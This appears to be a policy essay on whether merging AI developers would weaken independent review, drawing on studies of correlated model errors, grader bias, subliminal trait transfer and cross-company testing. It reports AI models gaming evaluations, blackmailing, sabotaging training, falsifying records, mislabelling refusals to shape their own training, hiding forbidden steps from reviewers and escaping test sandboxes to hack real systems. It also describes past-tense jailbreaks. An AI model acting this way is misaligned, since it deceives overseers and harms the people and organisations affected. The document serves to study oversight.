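The last two rows come from a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others fixed. "More accurate" means one standard deviation above the average model. On Helm, two average models from different companies chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, and two from the same company about 62 percent. Two models well above average in accuracy did so about 74 percent of the time, even if different companies had built them. On Hugging Face, where the design of each model is public, sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points.

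Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even models with no shared flaws would agree more often than random guessing predicts. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that better models may choose the wrong answers that are closest to right. But some of the overlap is too large for that to explain, even between models from different companies. A Google model and a model from Writer, a smaller company, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions they both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

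Shared errors also distort grading. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. The grader overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. The overstatement was often greatest for models from the grader's own company. Models better than the grader lost marks when they correctly answered questions it had got wrong.

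Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer interviews the quarter of applicants that its model ranks highest. If every employer used the same model for the same job, the same three-quarters of applicants would never get an interview. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only 0.3 percent would get no interviews (0.75²⁰). With 20 different models, about 20 percent got none, though some of them may have been poor candidates whom any sensible employer would reject. Exclusion rose somewhat when all the employers used different models from one company, but the increase was small compared with the effect of using a single model.

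### Current models and correlated errors

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had pairwise correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, and all three overestimated how often the answer would be yes. Some of the answers had probably been in the training data, but removing the questions whose answers seemed to have leaked left the average correlation almost unchanged, at 0.78.

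Spiro overstates the findings in concluding that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise". Spiro measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two forecasters who always said 50 percent would have perfectly correlated errors, because they would miss each outcome by the same amount. Part of the correlation would therefore appear between any two forecasters answering the same questions. Spiro compares the models' correlation with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people, but that range comes from earlier research on other questions. The three models are also well out of date.

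Studies of newer models mostly measure whether two models are wrong on the same questions, which is the correlation r that determines how often two reviewers both miss a flaw. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. By one standard measure, the three together carried as much information as 1.4 independent judges. Three Gemini models had a correlation of 0.42 on the same material.

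Among these six models, pairs from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, and pairs of Gemini models averaged 0.40. Google was the only company with more than one model in the group, so this is a narrow test of whether sharing a developer increases correlation. A difference in ability mattered much more, with a correlation of only 0.07 between a frontier model and a small open one. Adding five small models to the six frontier models raised the accuracy of a majority vote from 90.0 to 91.5 percent, even though the small models made many more mistakes. A vote among only GPT, Claude and Grok was more accurate, at 93.3 percent.

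*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared 15 models from nine developers. The average error correlation was 0.528 between models from the same developer and 0.459 between models from different developers. On a harder set of questions, the two correlations were nearly equal, at 0.402 and 0.380.

Chen also found that all 67 models in a larger pool, from 21 developers, got the same 17 of 330 maths problems wrong. That is 5.2 percent, more than twice what pairwise correlations predicted. The beta-factor model assumes shared failures of this kind. But an error in the answer key would produce the same pattern by marking every correct model wrong, and with only 17 problems, a few such errors would matter. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) similarly reports that all nine AI judges on a panel were wrong on 5.1 percent of items, whereas independent judges would almost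 never have all been wrong on the same item.

Separately built models don't always make the same mistakes. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports that the errors of Claude and Gemini were nearly uncorrelated across 62 tasks (0.12), while eight other models had an average correlation of 0.90. Overlap in errors therefore depends heavily on the task and on which models are compared.

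Choosing models whose errors are less correlated may not prevent many joint mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open models on true and false claims, using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Choosing two models from different families rather than one lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with another kind of probe it rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. Across individual pairs, the share ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent. Someone choosing a second model as a reviewer would do better to test particular pairs than to rely on picking a different developer.

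### Shared difficulty or shared blind spots

Two models can fail together simply because a question is hard. To account for this, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the two leaderboards in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Nikhil Garg worked on both papers. They estimated each model's ability and each question's difficulty, then checked whether models still agreed more than those estimates predicted. Most of the apparent overlap shrank, and in some cases models agreed slightly less than predicted.

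Finding no correlation after adjusting for question difficulty doesn't prove that models are independent, because difficulty is estimated from which models fail. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI models, the correlation between them seemed to vanish. Questions that all the OpenAI models missed looked hard because the analysis included no other company's models that might have got them right. The correlation among the OpenAI models reappeared as Jo and colleagues added other companies' models. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any overlap.

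On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the models formed two clusters that matched their origins better than their strengths in particular subjects, so some similarity by origin remains. The models on the Helm leaderboard are too alike to settle the question. Their errors may be independent except that some questions are hard for all of them, or the models may share so much that the data can't reveal it.

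Difficulty alone can produce correlations as high as those among frontier models. In the earlier example, two reviewers each miss 5 percent of easy flaws and 80 percent of subtle ones. Neither influences the other, yet the correlation between them is 0.56, the same as for GPT, Claude and Grok. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, and the average correlation between frontier models on the same questions rose only from 0.465 to 0.467. But they measured difficulty by how small open models performed, and different questions may be hard for frontier models.

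The right baseline depends on the decision. A developer relying on two AI reviewers should use the raw overlap in their errors, because a flaw that both miss gets through whatever the reason. A government considering a merger should instead look at how much more alike two models' errors are when the models come from one developer, because questions that are hard for every model will stay hard whoever owns the models. Comparing same-company and cross-company pairs on the same questions removes most of the effect of difficulty. On ordinary questions, the gap between the two kinds of pairs is usually small.

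### Cheating, blackmail and sabotage

Exam questions are only indirect evidence about misalignment, because a model can answer chemistry questions correctly and still behave dangerously. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported how often models cheated on its cybersecurity tests, in which a model must hack a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut that the rules forbid or that falls outside the task, such as looking up the solution online or attacking the software that runs the test.

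*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports cheating rates for five models from two developers, each based on 475 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 14.1, 11.4 and 12.6 percent of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview in 9.1 and 7.8 percent. Both developers' models therefore share the fault, although every OpenAI model cheated more often than either Anthropic model, and the kinds of cheating varied widely between models. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods shape the behaviour.

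These rates don't show whether the models cheated on the same tasks, or whether one would have detected another's cheating. When AISI asked the models about their own cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time. This result is more worrying for anyone who wants models to check each other, because a model that treats a shortcut as legitimate may well approve it in another model's work.

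*Agentic misalignment*, a 2025 Anthropic study, found a more alarming fault shared by models from several developers. Researchers gave 16 models control of a fictional company's email. Each model learned that an executive planned to replace it that day with a model that had different goals, and that the executive was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. In a second scenario, all 16 models leaked confidential documents to a competitor at least sometimes.

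Some of this similarity came from the design of the test. The researchers deliberately closed off the harmless options, and models that faced neither a threat nor a conflict of goals almost never misbehaved. They also refined the scenarios on two Claude models, so they may have missed faults found only in other developers' models. Models from the same company also differed widely, with blackmail rates ranging from 15 to 80 percent for OpenAI's models and from 10 to 96 percent for Anthropic's.

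Developers' models have since diverged. *From 8B to Frontier*, a LessWrong post, describes similar tests on 22 models from nine developers. Recent OpenAI and Anthropic models misbehaved in at most 1 percent of runs, while DeepSeek V3.2 did so in up to 100 percent of runs in a simulated murder scenario. Some models may have learned to recognise a well-known test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 percent when researchers suppressed its internal signs of knowing it was being tested.

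Lynch and colleagues searched for new faults in 14 recent models from six developers. Several of the faults they found were concentrated in particular models or companies.

| Fault in a simulated task | Where it was common | Where it was rare |
|---|---|---|
| Secretly sabotaging a training run | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 11 of 20 runs | Ten other models: none in 200 runs |
| Altering records to hide a fraud | DeepSeek V4: 20 of 20 runs | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash: none in 20 runs each |
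| Mislabelling another model's refusal | Five Claude models: 62–86% of calls | Models from four other developers: 1–14% of calls |

The mislabelling test matters most for independent checks. Each judge read transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, for example to help with mass surveillance. The correct label was "non-compliant", but Lynch and colleagues told the judge that this label would help train future models not to refuse. Claude judges often gave the wrong label, apparently to protect behaviour they approved of. When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that the wrong label would discourage refusals, Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74 to 3 percent.

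A second judge from the same company would have been almost useless here. Claude Mythos Preview mislabelled 85.6 percent of calls and Claude Opus 4.7 mislabelled 83.3 percent, so on the same set of transcripts both must be wrong at least 68.9 percent of the time (0.856 + 0.833 − 1). Gemini 3.1 Pro mislabelled only 1.1 percent, so if it were paired with either Claude model, both judges would be wrong at most 1.1 percent of the time.

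Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking developers by these rates, because they looked for failures in some models more than others and chose transcripts about issues that Claude models treat as important. Gemini or GPT judges might be just as biased about something else. But the biases would then differ between developers, so judges from different developers could catch each other's biases.

### Why separately built models converge

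Shared training data is the most obvious explanation, since every frontier developer relies heavily on the public internet. Spiro found that the models' biases across five subjects closely resembled those of human forecasters before ChatGPT's release, which suggests the models learned them from people. With only five subjects, though, the resemblance could be a coincidence.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) explains why errors caused by shared data are hard to remove. Suppose one case in 1,000 is of an unusual kind. A random training set of 1,000 examples has a 37 percent chance of containing none (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and then no model trained on it will have seen such a case, however often the developer retrains. With 5,000 examples the chance is below 1 percent. Other errors come from randomness in the training process, and a developer can reduce those by training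 several models on the same data. A merged project could therefore recover some independence cheaply, but not the independence that comes from using different data. Separate companies also lack that independence if they all download the same websites.

Similar training methods probably contribute too. After pre-training, most developers use human or AI feedback to make models helpful, and Spiro suggests that this may push them towards the same habits. Hossain and colleagues tested a version of this idea by further training three small open models on people's preferences. The correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. This is evidence that feedback training isn't enough on its own to cause shared errors, although the experiment was tiny compared with a frontier developer's training. A company's own training can also make its models distinctive, which is the most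 likely reason that Claude judges shared a bias that other judges mostly lacked.

People also carry methods between companies. For example, Dario Amodei and Jan Leike both moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. Staff who learned to build and test models in the same place may overlook the same problems when they work for different companies. None of these studies separates that influence from the effects of published research, which every developer can read.

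Models can converge on the same mistakes without any common influence. As models improve, they stop missing easy questions, and their remaining errors are concentrated on the hardest ones. This may be why the errors of the more accurate models in Kim and colleagues' data overlapped more. If so, overlap will probably keep rising as models improve, even between models from companies that share nothing.

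### Mistakes by models and mistakes by companies

All these measurements concern models, but a merger would also combine companies. Companies can make mistakes in deciding which dangers to test for, which results to believe and when to release a model. Two companies can build similar models and still make these decisions differently. A company's staff can also notice a fault in their own model. Claude Opus 4 had the joint highest blackmail rate of the 16 models in the 2025 tests, and Anthropic's own staff designed the tests, found the problem and published it.

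Companies can also fail to fix the same problem when their models differ. AISI notes that researchers had reported cheating by frontier models more than a year before its own tests. By July 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had trained its models to stop, although the two companies' models cheated in different ways. The problem may be hard to fix, or competition may have left both companies too little time to fix it. A merger would ease the time pressure but wouldn't make the problem itself easier to fix.

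Nobody has measured how strongly the decisions of different AI companies are correlated, so we can't tell from the overlap in models' mistakes how much a merger would reduce the independence of the people who check those models. Model errors and errors in a company's judgement become harder to separate as developers use AI for more of their safety reviews, because a fault in the model can then distort the company's decisions.

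### How much independence a merger would remove

The correlations allow a rough estimate of the share of flaws that two AI reviewers would both miss. If each misses 20 percent of flaws and their errors are independent, both would again miss 4 percent. The table applies the earlier formula for two reviewers to the correlations in three studies.

| Source of the correlation | Both miss, different developers | Both miss, same developer |
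|---|---|---|
| Gorbett and colleagues | 8.2% (r = 0.26) | 9.8% (r = 0.36) |
| Chen | 11.3% (r = 0.459) | 12.4% (r = 0.528) |
| Hossain and colleagues | 10.7% (r = 0.42) | 10.4% (r = 0.40) |

On these figures, reviewers from separate companies are already far from independent. Using two different models from one developer instead would let through at most another 1.6 percent of flaws. Using one model for both reviews would be considerably worse. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that the errors of different small models on estimation questions had a correlation of 0.591, while repeated answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906. The share of flaws that both reviewers miss would then rise from 13.5 to 18.5 percent, almost as high as with a single reviewer.

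The number of distinct models therefore seems to matter more than the number of owners. This is reassuring about a merger only if the merged project keeps building distinct models, but supporters of a merger want to end duplicated pre-training. Models that share a lineage can make very similar mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' data, two of Meta's Llama models, one of which was based on the other's language model, chose the same wrong answer on 97 percent of the questions they both missed. Current comparisons of models from the same company may also understate the effect of a merger, because those models can come from separate training runs and compete with rivals built elsewhere.

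Averages across ordinary questions also hide the rarer faults that a second developer is most useful for catching. If a merged project trained all its models the way Anthropic trains Claude, it would lose the outside judges that labelled Claude's refusals correctly. If it adopted Google's methods, every model might share Gemini 3.1 Pro's tendency to sabotage work it objected to. To avoid this, the project would need to keep at least two separately trained lines of models and test them for shared faults before letting one review another.

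## What changes when AI systems review their own developer's work

AI systems now write most of the leading developers' code and do a growing share of their safety research. They also grade other models' answers and help to train their successors. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the first OpenAI model trained under the supervision of earlier OpenAI models, according to *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks Explained* (Zeeb, 2026). The same fault in a model can therefore affect a piece of work, the test of that work and the review of the test. Every company already runs this risk, but other developers' models can still examine its releases. A merged project with a single model lineage would lose that check, except from models built abroad.

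*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if no model is trying to sabotage anything. Suppose AI agents write ten papers on whether the next model is scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden goal. All ten are reassuring, and a reassuring paper is twice as likely if the model is safe as if it is scheming. If the papers' errors are independent, a reader who began with a 50 percent suspicion of scheming should lower it to 0.1 percent. If all ten share one flaw, they count as a single paper, and the suspicion should fall only to 33 percent. If two independent model lineages had written five papers each, the ten would count as two papers, and the suspicion should fall to 20 percent.

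Bowkis and colleagues trace such shared flaws to the agents' common weights and training, to biases that human reviewers share, and to methods the whole field uses. Adding a second model lineage helps with only the first of these sources. Human reviewers may not catch the remaining flaws, because training on human approval tends to leave the mistakes people are least likely to notice.

### Graders that favour similar models

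Developers who use a model as a grader often avoid letting it grade its own answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether that is enough. They measured how similar two models are with a statistic called CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would give the same answer. Two models that are each right on 80 percent of four-option questions would agree about 65 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²/3). If they agree 83 percent of the time, κ is about 0.5, halfway between expected agreement and complete agreement. The full version uses the probability that each model assigns to each option, so two models that are almost evenly split between the same two answers count as similar even if their top choices differ.

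Nine open models graded written answers by 39 models to thousands of hard exam questions, without an answer key. Every grader gave higher marks to models more like itself, and the correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84. Some of this reflects ability, since a good grader resembles other good models. After adjusting for accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. One large Qwen model marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored 51 percent on the multiple-choice version and the small Qwen model 41 percent.

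Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions increased the similarity only slightly, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. But CAPA, like a comparison with random guessing, ignores that some wrong answers are more plausible than others. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. If the trend has continued, it weakens the case for separate companies as well as for a second lineage, because a rival's model becomes a less independent grader as both models improve.

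Models are sometimes even more lenient with their own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), a study of ten frontier models, found that this leniency was strongest when a model rated an action it had just taken, and much weaker or absent when it rated actions by other models or people.

A developer can avoid much of this leniency by showing the work to a fresh copy of the model without hinting at who produced it. Self-recognition may not be the cause of the leniency. *Style, Not Self* (2026) attributes models' ability to identify their own code to surface style. It found only one clear preference, Claude Haiku's for its own solutions, which did not hold under the study's controls. Using a fresh copy and hiding the work's source do not help when the grader has the same blind spot as the model it grades.

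### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Models also influence each other through training data. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes it step by step. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls, ask it to continue lists of numbers, and discard any reply that contains anything other than numbers. They then train a "student", which starts from the same base model, on the remaining lists. The student never sees the instruction about owls, but it often names the owl as its favourite animal.

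Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models that started from different random weights. Their proposed mathematical explanation is that a student with the same starting weights as its teacher moves closer to the teacher when it imitates the teacher's outputs, whatever they are about. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise finds that the signal depends partly on internal features specific to one model.

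Using different models as teacher and student limits subliminal learning but does not always prevent it. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) varied what the teacher and student had in common, using two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo. The table shows how often a student became more likely than every comparison student to name the teacher's animal, and the median increase in those cases.

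| Teacher and student | Clear transfer | Median increase when clear |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% of runs | 35.3 points |
| Pythia: same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia: different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo: different starting weights, same data | 48% | 3.4 points |
| OLMo: different starting weights and data | 37% | 2.5 points |
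| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Filtering the data did not stop a hidden preference from passing from one model to another, but using a student model with a different origin greatly weakened the transfer. This is direct evidence for the value of a second lineage. If a merged project's model acquired a hidden preference and then wrote training data for other versions built on the same base, those versions could acquire it too, and a person reading the data might find nothing wrong. A model from another lineage would usually acquire much less of it. A successor that the project pre-trained from new random weights would also have some protection, so the danger is greatest among versions of one base model.

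Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it disappeared when they trained all of a student's weights instead of a small add-on called a LoRA adapter, and that changing the student's instructions often removed it. Feng and colleagues also saw almost no transfer with full training on 25,800 number lists. The student named the cat 3 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent with the smallest adapter. But transfer grew as Feng and colleagues added data, and Tang and colleagues produced it with full training in a small model. A frontier developer therefore can't rely on its large datasets to prevent transfer.

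Having a different origin from its teacher protects a student model much less when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for each next word, a common way to train one model from another. With this method, Tang and colleagues passed a preference for bears between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In 13 of the 30, the teacher built from a different model influenced the student more than a teacher built from the student's own base model did. Preferences can also pass between model families through ordinary prose, though Feng and colleagues note that readers can often find traces of them in the text.

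These experiments mostly concern animal-related traits and small models, and nobody knows how well the results carry over to dangerous goals in frontier models. They also measure whether one model acquires a trait from another, not whether it detects the trait. A model from a second lineage could therefore be free of a fault and still fail to report it in the model it reviews.

### Auditors that share the fault

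Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues studied what activation oracles notice. These oracles are models trained to answer questions in plain language about another model's internal activity. The researchers made some small models fixate on Italian food and others on military submarines. An oracle built on an Italian-food model rarely detected the food fixation in other models, but it did detect the submarine fixation. An oracle built on a submarine model showed the reverse pattern, and one built on a model with neither fixation could detect both.

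Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that an oracle learns to ignore whatever is present throughout its training, including its own base model's quirks. All the models in this test shared an ancestor, so the auditor only needed to be free of the fault in question. A project could sometimes achieve that by building its auditor on an earlier version of the same model. If the fault arose during pre-training, however, there may be no clean earlier version, and a separately pre-trained model might be the only clean starting point. The experiment did not test whether an oracle from one lineage can read the internal activity of a model from another.

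### What AI researchers can already do

AI agents are already useful safety researchers on problems with clear tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten failures to reduce in small open models, including deception and sycophancy. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, trying them and sharing the scores. Their best methods reduced all ten failures, and the improvements held on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

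The agents also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures those ideas covered. The comparison favours the agents, because each researcher had up to eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. But the agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the researchers.

Another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 had to approve the agents' code, as would happen in a project with only one model lineage. Chen and colleagues excluded 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs for cheating, a figure that covers only the cheating they detected. Some agents had concealed a forbidden step, such as using test data, to get past the automated review. Hidden tests, which the operating system kept out of the agents' reach, were a stronger safeguard than this review because they did not depend on the reviewer's judgement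 of the code.

In this work, agents that explored a wider range of methods did not score better, perhaps because the tests quickly showed what worked. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 different starting prompts so they wouldn't all pursue nearly the same ideas. The copies beat a human team, but The Decoder reported that the gains vanished in production.

AI models are much worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better proposal in 92 pairs of safety proposals on which experienced researchers had strong preferences. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for another researcher. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points,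 so the ranking of the models is unreliable. The evidence that models are weak overall is stronger, although the test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong.

Adding a model from a second lineage does not supply judgement that both models lack. Suppose two models each choose correctly from a pair of options 60 percent of the time and err independently. When they agree, they are right 69 percent of the time, still below the estimate for one researcher, and they disagree on nearly half of the pairs. People still need to decide what to study and which results to trust. They may also need to do much of the ordinary work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks at Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

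### Two lineages in one project

A merged project could pre-train two models from different starting weights and have each review the other's work. Adapting one base model in two ways would take far less compute, but the two models would share a lineage, as the teacher and student did in the original subliminal learning experiments.

A second lineage would take a lot of compute, but probably not more than a developer could spare. In the earlier example of three merging companies, one that repeated all the capability work would take 94 of the 206 units of compute that the merger could make available for safety. That would leave 112 units, about six times what the separate companies had used for safety. Sharing discoveries between the lineages would reduce the compute needed but also make the lineages more alike.

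A smaller second model might be nearly as useful as another company's frontier model. Hossain and colleagues found that frontier models share far fewer errors with small models than with each other. If a frontier reviewer misses 20 percent of flaws and a small one misses 40 percent, the correlation of 0.07 between their errors means that about 9.4 percent of flaws get past both, compared with 10.7 percent for two frontier reviewers from different companies. However, the small model would probably raise more false alarms, and it might miss nearly all of the subtlest flaws, which matter most.

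Whether shared data would defeat the plan depends on the type of fault. In OLMo, different starting weights gave most of the protection against traits passed on through number lists, even when both models had learned from the same data. Shared data is a more serious problem for ordinary mistakes. Models from separate companies already make many of the same ones, and two lineages trained on one project's data would be unlikely to share fewer.

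Shared methods could do more damage, especially after pre-training. Bowkis and colleagues point out that agents trained against the same reward model, which scores their answers during training, inherit its biases. Several Claude models mislabelled other Claude models' refusals, probably because of shared training. A project that paid for two pre-training runs but then gave both models identical feedback could reproduce the same bias in each. To avoid this, it would need different reward models and feedback data, preferably chosen by separate human teams.

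The project would also have to stop the lineages from training each other. Each could review the other's work, but neither should write the other's training data or supply the probabilities it learns from. Managers would be tempted to break this rule whenever one model was stronger, since training the weaker model on the stronger one's outputs is a quick way to improve it. They could check whether the separation still worked by planting a known fault in a copy of one model and seeing whether the other found it.

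## Do rival developers find each other's mistakes?

Separate companies should already provide reviewers with their own models, their own staff and a reason to find fault. Two model lineages inside a merged project would imitate this arrangement. So far, competitors have rarely reviewed each other's models directly. OpenAI and Anthropic have completed one systematic exchange of safety tests, in 2025, and it uncovered no serious danger. In 2026, developers helped each other more by admitting their own failures, so competitors knew where to look.

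### The 2025 exchange of tests

In the summer of 2025 the two companies ran their internal safety tests on each other's released models, and in August they published the results together. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which powered ChatGPT at the time. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests, but access was otherwise ordinary. OpenAI used the public API, the same interface customers' software uses, which doesn't expose a model's weights or training records (OpenAI, 2025).

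OpenAI's tests of Claude gave mixed results. Claude matched or beat OpenAI's best models at obeying a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. It did less well against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its rules. In tests of factual accuracy, Claude declined to answer as many as 70 percent of questions, which avoided false answers but made it less useful. On tests for scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 behaved best overall, while Opus 4 did worse with step-by-step reasoning on than off.

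Anthropic found that o3 was the most robust of OpenAI's models, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped with misuse more readily, and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs. No model from either company appeared seriously misaligned.

The jailbreak test shows what a competitor's testing can add and how it can go wrong. OpenAI put 60 forbidden questions to each model in about 20 disguises. Putting the question in the past tense worked best on Claude. When OpenAI asked for the most effective tactics for promoting racism "in the past", both Claude models listed them as history, while o3 and o4-mini resisted. But when OpenAI asked how restaurant owners used to deceive health inspectors, o4-mini answered and the other reasoning models resisted. Because these models fail on different questions, they are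 useful for reviewing each other.

Most of Claude's apparent disadvantage, however, came from OpenAI's automatic grader, which tended to mark tactful redirections as failures and made this error more often with Claude. In one case, a landlord wanted a professional way to keep out babies, the elderly and disabled people. Opus 4 replied with lawful criteria for choosing tenants and a reminder of fair-housing law, and the grader counted the attack as a success. OpenAI's staff found the errors by reading the answers and reported them, even though the raw scores alone would have made a competitor look worse.

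Neither company clearly found a flaw that the other had missed. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's concerns generally matched its own research priorities, and that it already had similar results showing the strength of its reasoning models. Anthropic's main addition was to try scenarios outside OpenAI's usual tests, such as whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior", and OpenAI took the results as further evidence that its models behaved well. Anthropic had expected this sort of benefit. VentureBeat quotes its view that no single research team can explore every productive idea for a test.

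Some of OpenAI's tests were also badly suited to finding Claude's weaknesses. For one of them, human testers had found conversations that led OpenAI's own models to disobey their instructions, and OpenAI replayed those conversations to Claude. Claude did better than o3, but OpenAI cautioned that Claude might have other weaknesses that the test didn't cover. Finding those would require attacking Claude from scratch, which takes much longer than rerunning an existing test.

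Later improvements are also hard to credit to the exchange. OpenAI pointed to GPT-5, which was less sycophantic, made up fewer facts and resisted misuse better. But GPT-5 came out in early August, before the companies published their results, and OpenAI had been working on all three problems anyway. The exchange may have done more for testing tools. OpenAI wanted more standardized software to make the next round easier, and Anthropic later released Petri, an open-source program in which AI agents build test scenarios for other models. A developer can run such a tool on a competitor's released model without negotiating a joint exercise. If every developer relies on the same tool, though, they will all overlook whatever its scenarios leave out.

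### The agreement that fell through

The companies later tried to make mutual testing binding. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that they and their lawyers had discussed a contract earlier that year to test each other's models for vulnerabilities and possible dangers. Under the proposed terms, as summarised by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones, and would have guaranteed not to keep the other's data.

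The companies' reasons for stopping are not public. Ehsan repeats earlier coverage saying they abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons", then suggests some obstacles, which are inferences and don't come from anyone involved. A tester learns where a competitor's model breaks, which is normally a trade secret. It also collects the model's answers and could use them to train a cheaper imitation, a practice called distillation. Liability is another obstacle, because a company that releases a model after a competitor's written warning has created evidence that it knew the risk. Elon Musk, who had floated a similar testing scheme, said that "the liability in that case would be enormous".

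Secrecy and distillation are less convincing explanations for this deal than for mutual testing in general, because the draft covered only models that were already on sale and prohibited keeping the data. Liability is a better explanation. A serious warning is more useful to the public than a trivial one, but it also leaves a more damaging record for the company that receives it. Liability would therefore push a company to act on a competitor's warning, but it also gives each company a reason not to invite one.

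Ehsan thinks a rule for every developer would solve this, because no company would then be worse off for going first. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months", but Microsoft owns stakes in both companies, and Ehsan expects it to profit if regulators require outside testing. Ehsan also warns that two dominant companies could certify each other in a way that keeps out newcomers without making anyone safer.

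### How the 2026 intrusions came to light

In 2026, models from several companies escaped the simulated networks where their hacking ability was being tested and broke into the computers of real organisations. The order of these incidents, and of the companies' admissions, matters for judging whether competitors act as checks.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems |
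| April | The earliest of three further Claude incidents takes place |
| May | Google's Gemini enters the systems of three companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic searches its test records and finds three incidents |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes them and urges other developers to search |
| 5 August | Meta confirms an intrusion by one of its models |
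| August | Anthropic finds the January incident |
| 18 September | Google confirms the May intrusions |

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own test runs. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it began reviewing 141,006 runs two days after the disclosure, stopped all its hacking tests that same day and had identified the three incidents by the next day. Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*, gives the same sequence. The earliest incident was then about three months old. Anthropic reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Without OpenAI's disclosure, these incidents might have stayed hidden for much longer.

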